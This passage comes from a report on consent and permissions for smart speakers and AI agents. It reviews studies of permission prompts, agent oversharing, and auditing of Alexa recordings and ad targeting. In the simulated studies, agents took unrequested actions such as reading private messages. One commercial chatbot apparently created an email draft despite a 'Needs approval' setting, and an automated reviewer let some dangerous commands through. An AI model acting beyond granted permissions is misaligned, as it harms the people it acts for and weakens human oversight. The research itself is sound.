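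Another approach is to ask only when the answer is uncertain. For *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (2017), Primal Wijesekera and colleagues followed 131 phone users and built software that learned from their past choices. It predicted their decisions correctly 96.8% of the time, with about a quarter as many errors as the usual method of asking once and reusing the answer. Fewer prompts should mean less fatigue. But if people had been accepting requests out of habit, the software would reproduce that habit. It would also be least reliable for a new kind of access, when a household most needs to be asked.

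The browser evidence applies only partly to consent prompts. A security warning works if people turn back, and most have little reason to continue to a site that may steal their password. The right answer to a consent prompt differs between households, so the prompt works if people's answers match what they want. Browser makers also want people to heed their warnings, whereas a company asking for data usually wants them to agree.

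### Devices without a screen

Most of these experiments used screens, so applying their findings to smart speakers is partly inference. Defaults probably matter more on a speaker, because its settings are usually in a phone app that many members of the household never open. A feature that is on by default, such as Follow Up Mode on Alexa+, can affect everyone in the room, though only the account owner is likely to know where to turn it off. When a company automatically moves customers to a new version, the new defaults also apply to people who were not shown a setup screen.

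A spoken prompt is harder to miss than a line of small print, but listeners can't look back to check for the word "not", which many people overlooked even in writing. They also have to answer fairly quickly if they want to continue, and defaults had the most influence in White and colleagues' experiments when people had little time. Reading out a separate choice for each category of data would take so long that a tired listener might agree just to end it.

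Alexa lets people grant some outside skills access to personal data by speaking, without opening the app. In *Legal Obligation and Ethical Best Practice* (2023), William Seymour, Mark Coté and Jose Such recognize that this is more convenient but warn that asking mid-conversation can undermine informed consent. It may also be unclear whether Amazon or the skill's developer is speaking, whereas a phone's system prompts at least look distinctive.

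The speaker could briefly announce a request for data access, leave the access off, and send the details to the owner's phone to consider later. The request would still come at a relevant moment, and the owner would have time to think. But it would also add to the notifications on the phone, where AI agents may be requesting approvals too, so this approach would help only if the company used it sparingly.

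A phone prompt usually reaches the phone's owner, while a smart speaker's prompt reaches whoever is in the room. If Maria and Ben share a home, Maria might say yes to a question meant for Ben, or Ben might agree in the app to a feature that mostly records Maria. Better timing and clearer wording would make each of them more likely to understand the request, but the device would still need to determine whose consent is required.

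## How people grant permissions to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools, accounts and data to carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. If Ben asks one to get his mother, Maria, to her next clinic appointment, it might search his email for the time, look up her address, book a taxi, pay with his card and text her when to be ready. Ben could approve of the trip without having thought of half of these steps.

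### Why older permission models suit agents badly

A phone app can request all its permissions at installation, or request each one when it needs it. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* that neither approach is enough for agents. Asking at installation works only if the developer knows in advance what data the app will use, but an agent determines this during the task, partly from what its tools request. Asking at run time works for an app that needs a handful of permissions, such as access to the camera and the user's location, but an agent may need many for a single task. If each task required six permissions, a user who set five tasks a day would face 30 requests a day and might find it easier to do the tasks without the agent.

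Agents can also request data that a task doesn't need. Outside developers write many of the tools that agents use. If a booking tool's instructions call vaguely for "relevant" traveler details, an agent could send a passport number for a domestic flight. A dishonest developer could also write a tool to collect the number deliberately. Designers often give agents access to far more data than any one task requires, because an agent can't use data it can't find.

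Wu and colleagues think asking for permission in advance could still work for some decisions, such as linking an email account. But linking the account doesn't determine which messages the agent may read for a given task, or which details it may pass to a taxi company.

### Sharing too much with a simulated assistant

Wu and colleagues recruited 205 Americans for an online study in which they trained an imaginary personal assistant. Participants read 20 requests, such as one to retrieve last year's tax details. For each piece of data involved, they chose whether the assistant should always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. In five of the requests, the researchers included data that the task didn't need. They also asked participants about privacy at the start, which tends to make people more careful, and warned them throughout that the assistant might collect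 too much.

Still, 97% of participants overshared at least once, and nine in ten did so in at least 15% of their decisions. People shared unnecessary items 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed them, and 38% of the time when they knew it didn't. Telling people what a task needs would therefore probably reduce oversharing but not end it.

Participants also withheld data that tasks needed, including a child's name 65% of the time and passport information 54% of the time. The researchers call this under-permissioning, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. A parent may prefer a worse result to sharing a child's name with an agent.

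Requests for unnecessary data made people more cautious. For these requests, 79% of participants chose "never share" at least once, compared with 68% for ordinary requests, and 74% chose "always share" at least once, compared with 83%. The drop in "always share" may be partly because only five requests included unnecessary data, which gave people fewer chances to choose it. But fewer chances should also have made "never share" less common, and it became more common.

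On average, participants chose "always share" for 42% of smart-home data, compared with 22% of financial data. But the study's smart-home tool controlled lights, so the result doesn't show how freely people would share data from a camera or a door lock.

### Predicting the next answer

Wu and colleagues propose software that answers permission requests on the user's behalf. A language model predicts each decision from the person's earlier ones and from details such as age and attitude to privacy. A recommender system, like those that suggest films, also draws on the choices of people who have answered similarly.

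| Method | Share of requests it answers | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Full history of the person's decisions | 100% | 85.1% |
| Full history, confident predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |
| History from one to four requests | 100% | 77.7% |
| No history | 100% | 66.9% |
| Saying yes to everything | 100% | 69.3% |

The last row follows from the data, in which 5,244 of the 7,563 decisions were to share. Without a history, the software was slightly less accurate than a rule of always sharing, but it overrode only about 31% of refusals, while the rule would override them all. Even with a full history, it would have shared data in about 15% of the cases where the person had said never to.

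Errors also add up over a task. If an agent needs six items and the software is right about each 85.1% of the time, it will get all six right about 38% of the time (0.851^6). Real errors probably cluster, which would make the figure somewhat higher, but Ben should still expect a fair number of tasks to include a decision he would not have made.

The test was also easier than real use would be, because the researchers trained and tested the software only on "always" and "never" answers. On average, participants limited more than half of their answers to one occasion and asked to be consulted again. The accuracy figures therefore exclude the decisions people most clearly wanted to make themselves.

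Predicting from a person's background alone is harder still. *PrivacySIM* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models could predict the answers about sharing data that 1,000 people gave in five studies, including that of Wu and colleagues. The models received each person's experience with AI, stated privacy attitudes and, where available, demographics, but none of their earlier decisions. The best model matched 40.4% of the answers, which isn't comparable with the 66.9% above because many questions had four or five possible answers. Stated attitudes were often not the best predictor. People with the most experience of AI, who may also be the most likely to hand decisions to an agent, were the hardest to predict.

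Even a perfect prediction would show only what Ben would have said. A neighbor who correctly guesses that Ben would lend him a ladder still doesn't have permission to take it. Ben could authorize the software to decide for him, but, as with any broad authorization, this would be real consent only if he substantially understood what he was authorizing.

Ben would need to know roughly which kinds of data the software would decide about, how often it would be wrong, and that it relies partly on strangers' choices. Wu and colleagues found that when the recommender system was wrong, the language model still tended to follow it. Ben's email could then go to a company because people who resemble him had shared theirs, which is a poor basis for saying he agreed. Even accurate predictions of Ben's choices would not show whether Maria wants the taxi company to know where she is going.

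Automating refusals raises fewer problems. If the software wrongly withholds an address, the taxi doesn't come and Ben can correct the mistake. But he may never find out that it wrongly shared one, and he can't take the address back. Wu and colleagues suggest automating only confident predictions and leaving the rest to the user. At their strictest threshold, people would still make about three-quarters of the decisions.

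### Rules that put off the decision

People could instead write their own rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 Americans who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

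One group of participants approved or denied every action. For another group, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The referred actions included all seven that nobody had requested. The remaining participants set separate rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

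| | Decided every action | Model reviewed first | Wrote rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when asked. This was true even for private information, where only 10 of the 35 rule writers chose "never", although it would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing useful.

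People who would have refused may have written "never" and so received no prompt, which would raise the approval rate among those who were asked. But this can't explain the whole difference, because 19 of the 35 people who wrote rules (54%) let the agent read private messages, either by rule or when asked, compared with 35% of those who decided every action. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, although the experiment can't test this. Participants reported high control under all three designs, so feeling in control is a poor measure of how much a design protects people.

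The evidence is limited, partly because Yan added 19 of the 35 rule writers after the initial random assignment. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the rule writers differed reliably only from the group that decided every action. Participants also did not risk their own money or messages. They may have welcomed some "unrequested" actions, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the people who decided every action allowed.

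### Permission settings in commercial agents

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems for letting users control an agent's permissions. They also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These agents tended either to ask for approval very often or to let a language model review actions while giving the user little explanation or control.

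In its ordinary chat mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT asked before every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve actions in advance. They found no permission settings in its agent mode, which operates a browser, and the agent could open Gmail without asking.

With the "Needs approval" setting selected, Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, and the researchers reproduced this behavior at least three times. The only other settings were to always allow the action or to block it. An unsent draft does little harm, but someone who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably have expected to be asked first. Michael and Roesner say such products give an "appearance" of control while reducing actual control.

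Taking back access could be harder than giving it. When someone let Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, the permission lasted for that session, even if the person closed and reopened the session. As far as the researchers could tell, the only ways to remove the permission permanently were to use the computer's own security settings, where these allowed it, or to uninstall the app.

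The research proposals were often no better in this respect. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission after granting it. Two other proposed systems learned from users' decisions but offered no way to prevent or undo that learning. Michael and Roesner object that such systems treat one decision as valid in all future circumstances. For example, Ben might let an agent read his inbox to find a parcel's tracking number without expecting it to search there later for Maria's diagnosis.

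Commercial agents have since moved further toward automatic review. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions of its coding agent began using automated review by default on August 14 for most individual and team plans. Software allows actions it classifies as safe and blocks those it classifies as risky. In October, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps, which people use for much more than programming.

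### More auto-approval and more interruptions

The best public evidence of how people change their use of these controls over time comes from Claude Code, the same coding agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026, when the agent still asked for approval of each action by default. Users could turn on full auto-approve, which lets the agent act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them, while people with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

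More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets this as a different kind of oversight. New users check each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Between August and December 2025, interventions by the company's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. They may have had good reason to intervene less, because the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period. This fits the view that people give agents more access because they have found it worthwhile.

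The figures are also consistent with a decline in oversight. Users who approve each action review every one, whereas even experienced users interrupted only about one turn in eleven. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The five common reasons that Anthropic lists do not include the agent using data it should not have. The interruptions are therefore weak evidence that people monitored the agent's access, although they are good evidence of attention to the quality of its work.

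The figures also don't show that individual users changed their minds. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of those 80 stop using the product, the share of auto-approvers rises from 20% to 40%, although nobody has changed a setting. The published rates don't show whether the people who auto-approved were the ones who interrupted. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

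How much oversight people lose by giving up manual approval depends on how well it worked. In the article on its new default, Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate could be sensible. To test this, the company had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which resembles habituation to security warnings.

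The testers weren't risking their own files, and Anthropic published the result to support a change it wanted to make. Even if real users do somewhat better, they probably lose less protection by turning on auto-approve than the rise from 20% to 40% suggests. The result also casts doubt on Anthropic's view that experienced users monitor the agent effectively, since people who miss a dangerous command in a prompt seem unlikely to notice it without one.

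Anthropic's automated review blocked 89% of the same commands. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, accepts that this is better than constantly asking people to approve actions but notes that 11% would still get through. Software can often recognize a destructive command without knowing much about the user, but some decisions in a household depend on what the user wants, such as whether a taxi company may learn that Maria attends a memory clinic.

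Claude Code is also easier for its users to oversee than a home assistant is for a household. They mostly use it to write software, which they can test and review before release, and Anthropic says this makes programming unusually easy to supervise. A family can't test whether an assistant has shared the right details. The person supervising a coding agent has usually chosen to use it, whereas a home assistant also affects people who never made that choice.

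### Home assistants that act without asking

Comparable figures for homes are scarce. Amazon, Google and Apple do not appear to publish how often households approve requests, turn on automatic actions or later turn them off.

The closest equivalent to auto-approve is Hunches, the Alexa feature that guesses what a household wants. When Amazon introduced it in the United States in 2018, Alexa might offer to turn off a light that was still on when someone said goodnight. TechRadar's *Alexa can now control your smart home gadgets without voice commands* explains that the person had to confirm before Alexa acted. Grossman (2020), in *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask*, announced that customers could let Alexa act without asking, for example by turning off the lights or adjusting the thermostat when it inferred that everyone was out or asleep.

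In an undated interview from before Alexa+, Rohit Prasad of Amazon said that Alexa initiated more than 30% of its smart-home control actions. This figure is only loosely comparable with the Claude Code data. Prasad was describing both Hunches and routines, which people can set up themselves, so the figure may include switching a lamp on a user's schedule as well as turning one off on Alexa's own initiative. It also counts actions rather than households, and doesn't show whether people allowed more automatic actions as they gained experience.

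Amazon could study how permissions change over time by following the same households from their first month with Alexa to their third year, measuring how many allow automatic actions and how often someone reverses one. For example, if Alexa turns off the hall light at two in the morning while someone is standing there, that person will turn it back on, much as a programmer interrupts Claude Code.

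## Device measurements and studies of what households know

Companies publish little about what their home assistants record by mistake or how they use what people say. Outside researchers can't inspect the devices' software, so they have to work this out by controlling what goes into a device and observing what comes out.

Researchers can connect a speaker to the internet through a router that logs its traffic. Manufacturers encrypt the content, but the log still shows which servers the speaker contacts, when, and how much data it sends. Researchers play audio with a known transcript to find out what triggers a recording. To find out how a company uses spoken requests, they open accounts for invented people with different interests and compare the advertisements each one receives. Laws in some places also require companies to disclose the data they hold about an account.

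None of these methods can follow data inside a company. An audit might show that a request reached Amazon and that advertisers later paid more to reach that account, but researchers have to infer what happened in between.

### Accidental recordings

For *When Speakers Are All Ears* (2020), Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues played 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series to smart speakers made by Amazon, Google, Apple and Harman Kardon, twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They filmed the lights that show when a speaker is active and checked the subtitles to exclude cases in which someone had said the wake word.

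The researchers also looked for bursts of outgoing traffic. An idle Amazon Echo Dot's traffic to the relevant servers peaked at about 9 kilobytes a second, while a spoken question produced a peak of at least 15, so they treated anything above 12 as a probable recording. This method failed for Apple's HomePod, which sometimes sent more data when idle than when answering a question.

An older Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo" had the highest rate, 0.95 false activations an hour during the series *Riverdale*. Across all the series, it had 53 distinct false activations in the two American rounds, or at most about one for every two and a half hours of dialogue. A newer Echo Dot with the wake word "Alexa" had no more than 0.18 an hour for any series. Even at that rate, a home with four hours of conversation a day would have about 260 false activations a year.

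TechRadar's *Your smart speaker could be listening in on your conversations by accident* reported up to 19 accidental activations a day. That number apparently comes from preliminary results, which Dubois and colleagues have since replaced.

Most false activations lasted only a few seconds, but a tenth of the HomePod's lasted at least ten seconds, long enough to capture part of a private conversation. The phrase "I care about" could activate Alexa, and "head coach" could activate a speaker whose wake word was "Echo". Unclear speech, singing and Spanish dialogue also seemed to cause false activations, so devices may accidentally record people with strong accents or quiet voices more often. The researchers found no clear evidence of secret wake words or constant recording.

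Households would find it hard to learn which phrases to avoid, because most false activations occurred in fewer than a quarter of the replays. Some activations that occurred reliably on Echo Dots in November 2019 had largely stopped by February 2020. The researchers suspect that Amazon was adapting its software to the voices it heard. If so, the company may have reduced accidental recording by building profiles of people's voices, which is also a privacy concern.

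The recordings listed in an Amazon or Google account matched the camera footage in at least 96% of cases. Four times, a speaker lit up but no recording appeared in the account, and in three of these cases the speaker appeared to have sent audio, based on its network traffic. An owner who checks the list will therefore see nearly all the mistakes, but perhaps not every one.

These figures come from devices sold in 2019 and tested in a cabinet with television audio playing, so they don't measure how often current speakers activate by accident in a home. They still show that agreeing to a device that records after a wake word meant, in practice, accepting some recordings made without one.

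### From spoken requests to advertising

In *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, Iqbal, Nikkhah Bahrami and colleagues (2022) investigated whether talking to Alexa affected the advertisements people saw elsewhere. They set up nine Echo speakers, each with its own Amazon account and an assigned interest such as fashion, pets or religion. For each interest, they installed 50 popular skills and spoke sample commands to them. They also set up a tenth speaker and account, with which they used no skills.

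The researchers then visited websites while logged in to each account. On these sites, advertisers bid in automatic auctions to show each visitor an advertisement, and the bids are visible in the visitor's browser. Installing the skills made no clear difference to the bids. But after the researchers had talked to the skills, advertisers bid significantly more for six of the nine accounts than for the tenth. The median bid for the pets account was about five times as high as for the tenth.

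The paper's most striking figure, bids up to 30 times higher, needs more caution because it compares the highest bids for the health and fitness account with the average bid for the account that used no skills. Overall, bids for the health and fitness account were not significantly higher.

High bids are indirect evidence, but Amazon's own records support the finding. When the researchers requested their accounts' data, Amazon listed advertising interests for three accounts. It had sensibly linked the fashion account to fashion and beauty products, but at one point it also linked the smart-home account to pet supplies, which didn't fit. Amazon probably played the main part in the targeting, because all the working skills contacted Amazon and only 31 of the 450 skills contacted outside companies.

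At the time, the researchers could find no clear statement in Amazon's policies that it used Alexa interactions to target advertisements. Amazon added one after they published a draft of their results. Even an owner who had read every policy before then could not have given informed consent to this use. Owners couldn't have discovered it by using the device either, because an advertisement for a dehumidifier looks the same whether or not it was prompted by a question about air quality.

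Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Privacy*, studied the profiles that companies build from requests to voice assistants. Over 20 months, they gave Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri scripted questions and commands, then asked each company for the data it held.

Google had labelled 195 of 200 new accounts as homeowners within a week, before anyone had used them. When the researchers asked questions typical of a renter, Google corrected the label for eight in ten accounts. When they posed as parents, it never corrected the label "not parents". Alexa assigned no interests after factual questions, but it assigned the expected interest every time after commands such as adding a product to a shopping list. The researchers found no such labels for Siri.

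The labels took an average of 18 days to appear at Google and about eight at Amazon, so people would struggle to connect a label with what they had said, even if they knew where to look. This is a problem for the view that experience teaches people how much access to allow. A missing label doesn't prove that a company didn't use a request, since researchers see only what the company discloses.

Audits also go out of date quickly. Accuracy for four of Google's labels fell from 80% in spring 2023 to 20% in summer 2024, although Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues say they used the same method both times. Their tests ended before Amazon released Alexa+.

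Comparable public audits of Alexa+ and Gemini for Home are hard to find. The nearest equivalent, *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), tested nine AI assistants that people add to the Chrome browser and found that they typically relied on remote servers instead of running a model on the user's computer. According to UC Davis, whose computer scientists led the research, such assistants collect and share sensitive data without users' knowledge. Browser assistants handle web pages and forms, so the results can't show what Alexa+ does with a conversation or a camera image.

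### What owners know and do

Zhang and colleagues review earlier research suggesting that many owners do not understand how their devices handle data. A 2018 qualitative study by Lau and colleagues found that people gave up some privacy for usefulness, often with misplaced trust and little technical understanding. In 2019, Malkin and colleagues found that many owners did not know that companies stored their recordings permanently or that owners could review them. If owners do not know that a recording exists, their failure to delete it does not mean they approved of it.

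People also overestimate how long devices keep their data. *Evaluating Smart Home Device Users' Responses to their (Un)Confirmed Privacy Expectations* (Khatun, Sheikh Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 laboratory study by Al-Ameen and colleagues in which 58% of participants believed that a device stored their data forever, although it eventually deleted the data. About 30% believed that their smart-home devices did not collect personal details such as their name, when they did. Owners who were merely complacent would be unlikely to overestimate how long their data is kept, so much of the problem seems to be a lack of information.

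Others know enough to worry and take precautions. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 16 smart-speaker users in Riyadh and Jeddah, 13 of them men. Participants spent about a week keeping diaries, marking their speakers on maps of their homes and responding to imagined situations, such as a speaker ordering food after overhearing plans for a family gathering. The researchers then interviewed them.

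Many participants muted the microphone or unplugged the speaker before a private conversation. One unplugged it because she didn't trust the mute button. Others avoided sensitive subjects or kept the device in a bedroom, though some considered a bedroom too intimate a place for it. About half checked their recordings or adjusted the settings. The rest didn't know how or found the process frustrating, and one complained of "too many choices".

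Few privacy settings are as easy to understand as unplugging a speaker, or as certain to work. But unplugging it also stops the timer and the music, so a household can't use this method to withdraw consent to one kind of data collection and keep the rest of the service. It also has no effect on recordings the company already has.

These habits suggest that living with a speaker had not made the participants indifferent to it. One man, who had used smart speakers for eight years, said at first that he didn't mind about privacy but later described fears about passwords and leaked data. The study can't show whether such worries had grown or faded, because it interviewed people only once and included nobody who had given up their speaker. It also relied on participants' accounts of their own behavior, and people may remember unplugging a device more often than they did.

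When participants imagined the speaker ordering food by itself, some called it a violation of privacy, and one said he would cancel the order and remove his credit card. People who accept a speaker that answers questions may therefore still object when it starts to act on its own. These participants were responding to an imagined order, however, and might react differently to a real one that turned out to be useful.

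### Guests, children and domestic workers

Whoever decides where to put a speaker decides whose conversations it might record. One man in the Saudi study kept his in his bedroom and said his family didn't know about it. Another recalled that a female visitor had felt uncomfortable near a device with a camera, which she could object to only because she knew it was there. Dubois and colleagues point out that a device that activates by mistake can record people who never accepted its privacy policy.

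Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that bystanders often have different concerns from owners but lack the means to act on them. A guest can ask the host to unplug a speaker, though this may seem rude, or leave, which is harder for a roommate. One participant in the Saudi study solved the problem for his roommate by moving his speaker out of the living room, but this depended on his consideration rather than on any device setting.

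Children have even less choice. A father in the same study put a second speaker in his children's rooms to "integrate them with the device". Another asked whether children had unlimited access and whether he could change that. The first father may be giving his children a useful skill, but they will also grow up knowing only bedrooms with microphones. A parent can give permission for a child, but the child may disagree at fifteen, when there could be ten years of recordings.

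Domestic workers are in a different position because the person who controls the device also pays them. Suppose Ben hires a carer to look after his mother, Maria, on weekdays. The speaker might record the carer's phone calls, and the door lock would show when she arrived. She could ask Ben to turn the devices off, but she might fear losing the job, so her silence would be weak evidence of agreement. Ben receives the record both as a son who wants reassurance and as the carer's employer, and under contextual integrity, different norms apply to each role.

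The studies of owners described here can't show how domestic workers see these devices, because they cover users' experiences. Owners' accounts of guests' discomfort are secondhand and leave out guests who said nothing. Some people filmed by doorbell cameras have gone to court, but most bystanders leave no record of whether they objected.

### Where perceived risk jumps

Respondents to the Chinese survey by Zhang and colleagues rated the risk of different kinds of data use from 1 to 7. Their ratings rose sharply at certain points. This appears to count against smooth normalization, in which each extension of access should seem only slightly riskier than the one before.

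| Where the data goes | Average perceived risk |
|---|---|
| Stays on the device | 4.59 |
| Travels within the home network | 4.55 |
| Travels over the internet | 4.89 |
| Goes to the company that provides the assistant | 4.66 |
| Goes to other companies | 4.85 |

Moving data around the home barely changed respondents' ratings, but sending it over the internet raised them by 0.34 points on a seven-point scale. Passing data from the provider to other companies raised them by 0.19. Both increases are statistically reliable but small. Respondents also gave data that never left the device a rating above the midpoint.

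The interviews suggest that the jumps reflect distinctions people actually make. People described the home as a place where they had some control, and other companies as strangers. One compared sharing with third parties to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house." The purpose of the data also mattered. Sending a location over the internet to call a taxi raised perceived risk less than sending account details to view a map, because people saw sending the location as necessary for the service.

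So people don't seem to treat all extensions of access as a matter of degree. They may object if a company wants to pass recordings to an insurer, but not if it wants to keep them longer. But the survey measured opinions only once. The researchers note that such boundaries shift with experience and habituation, so the same people might report smaller jumps after five years with a speaker.

The thresholds also do little to stop one company from accumulating data. Alexa sends recordings to Amazon's servers from the first request, so a household crosses the home boundary on the first day. If the household later adds a calendar, an email account and a camera, all that data can go to Amazon without reaching another company. Ben could therefore connect every account and device that helps reveal Maria's memory problems without crossing a new threshold.

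A threshold also affects people's decisions only if they notice it. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which users could rarely identify who had developed an Alexa skill. Reassuring details can make a threshold less noticeable. When the survey said that data would be encrypted when sent over the internet, perceived risk fell to about the level for data that stayed in the home. As one interviewee pointed out, encryption protects data in transit but doesn't limit what the company does with it on arrival.

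Respondents who were more aware that an assistant collected a type of data tended to see more risk in it. One realized that smart lights could reveal sleeping hours and began to think of energy data as private. This may be because people had been comfortable partly because they didn't know what was collected, or because people who already worry find out more.

Studies that question the same people repeatedly appear to be scarce, and both Zhang and colleagues and Khatun and colleagues call for research over longer periods. *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026), an audit of Google Home, Alexa and Siri, cites a 2022 longitudinal field study by Szczuka and colleagues, which examined what children know about how voice assistants store and process data, not what access they would accept. Khatun and colleagues describe another project that showed three households the traffic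 from their own devices for six weeks. That is long enough to observe a family's first reactions, but not to learn whether a camera that bothered them at first still bothers them two years later.

### Showing owners their devices' traffic

Khatun and colleagues tested how owners respond when they can see where their devices send data. They used a theory from consumer research that people are more satisfied with a product, and more likely to keep using it, when it matches their expectations.

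In one field study, device owners installed IoT Inspector, a free program that monitors a home network. It showed them which companies' servers their devices contacted, how often, and which countries those servers were in. They could tick a box beside any connection they would want to block. Of the 152 people who completed the first questionnaire, 35 also completed the second, after spending at least five minutes with the program's report. All were unpaid volunteers who had joined a waiting list for the program, so they may have been unusually interested in the subject.

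Before seeing the report, 15 of the 35 participants disagreed that their devices kept their best interests in mind when handling personal data, and 11 agreed. Afterward, 28 said that most of their expectations had been confirmed. At least eight of those 28 must have been among the 15 who disagreed, so confirmed expectations don't necessarily indicate trust in the devices.

The second study was an online experiment with 132 American owners of smart speakers, televisions or cameras. The researchers showed each participant a made-up report, presented it as live traffic from the participant's own device, and explained at the end that it was made up. Half saw a report of about 0.2 megabytes of traffic to and from advertising companies, and half saw a report of about 2.1 megabytes.

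| | Field study, 35 people | Experiment, 132 people |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a stronger intention to keep using the device | Greater satisfaction | Greater satisfaction and more confidence in using the device |
| Predicted more willingness to block connections | Lower satisfaction | Greater concern about data collection |

The researchers measured "satisfaction" narrowly, by asking whether the benefits of the devices made up for the risks of sharing information. Unsurprisingly, people who said yes also planned to keep using the devices. The result fits the view that people weigh risks against benefits, but it doesn't show that they had estimated the risks correctly.

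In the experiment, people who were more concerned about data collection were more likely to say they would block connections when the choice was specific and took one click. In the field study, willingness to block was related to satisfaction instead. The researchers suggest that people looking at their own home network may have considered what they would lose by blocking, but the two groups also differed in other ways, and the field study was small.

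Surprisingly, people whose reports showed ten times as much advertising traffic did not become significantly less satisfied or more concerned about data collection. In this group, 60% said the report matched their expectations, compared with 58.5% of the others. People in a separate test could tell the two reports apart, so participants had probably noticed the amount of traffic. Many may have had no clear idea how much to expect.

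Their written answers give different reasons for the same "yes". Of the 130 who answered, 41 said the report confirmed practices they already knew about, 20 were relieved to see less sharing than they had feared, and 15 regarded the sharing as normal or unavoidable. One of the last group wrote that people are "almost never given a choice", which sounds more like digital resignation than approval. These 15 are the clearest sign of normalization in the study, but they are a minority, and nobody asked them when or why they came to think this way.

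Both studies measured intentions. The researchers did not observe anyone blocking a connection or giving up a device, and the connections in the experiment weren't real. Earlier research on privacy found that people disclosed more than they had said they would, so some who ticked the box might never follow through. Ticking it had no consequences for them, but blocking a television's connections at home might stop an app from working, and the owner might find that out only afterward.

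## How Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri expanded their access

In Khatun and colleagues' experiment, owners could tick a box beside any connection they wanted to block. Companies have not always offered such a clear choice when they changed what their assistants could do. Sometimes they asked customers first, sometimes they made the change and let customers undo it, and sometimes they withdrew an option that some people relied on. They have also added protections, some after bad publicity.

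### Human review of recordings

In 2019, journalists revealed that people working for Amazon, Google and Apple listened to customers' recordings. Bloomberg reported in April that Amazon had thousands of workers doing this. In July, the Belgian broadcaster VRT obtained more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings, including 153 that the assistant had apparently made without anyone saying its wake phrase. Later that month, an Apple contractor told the *Guardian* that Siri's reviewers regularly heard medical conversations, drug deals and couples having sex.

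Human reviewers can catch mistakes that software misses. But a customer who knew that Amazon used recordings to improve Alexa could easily have assumed that only software processed them. In terms of contextual integrity, the recordings went to recipients that many customers didn't know about and so could not have agreed to.

Apple and Google paused human review. Amazon continued it, but The Verge (2019) reported that the company offered a clearer way to opt out and stated in the Alexa app that recordings might be "manually reviewed". To opt out, owners had to open the app's settings, then "Alexa Privacy", then "Manage How Your Data Improves Alexa". Google said it would ask people to confirm that they wanted to take part before it resumed review. Apple stopped keeping Siri recordings by default, and The Verge noted that Amazon had chosen not to do the same.

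Apple left owners' recordings out of human review by default, while Amazon included them. Because many people keep the default settings, this difference probably affected more recordings than the clearer wording in Amazon's app did.

Amazon still says that people review an extremely small share of interactions. Even a small share can include requests from many homes. If a household makes 20 requests a day, or 7,300 a year, and reviewers check one request in 10,000, there is about a 52% chance that someone will review at least one of the household's requests that year.

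Amazon later added a stronger protection by letting customers choose not to have any recordings saved. If they did, Amazon also deleted all their existing recordings. This helped people who found the setting, although Amazon still received their audio.

### Children's recordings

In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million in civil penalties over its indefinite storage of children's Alexa recordings (Jackson, 2025, *Do You Hear What I Hear?*). The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and children's privacy laws, brought the case with the Justice Department. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act allows companies to keep a child's data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose it was collected for.

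The FTC's complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's recordings forever unless a parent asked it to delete them, and that even then it deleted the audio but failed to remove the transcripts from all its databases. The FTC argued that Amazon benefited from keeping this data because children speak differently from adults, which makes their recordings valuable for training speech recognition. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement required the company to delete inactive child accounts and restricted its use of data that parents had asked it to delete.

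The allegation about transcripts matters most for consent. A parent who deleted a child's recordings would reasonably have believed that Amazon no longer had the child's words. If the FTC was right, Amazon kept them as transcripts after the parent had withdrawn consent, and the parent could not have found this out by using the speaker.

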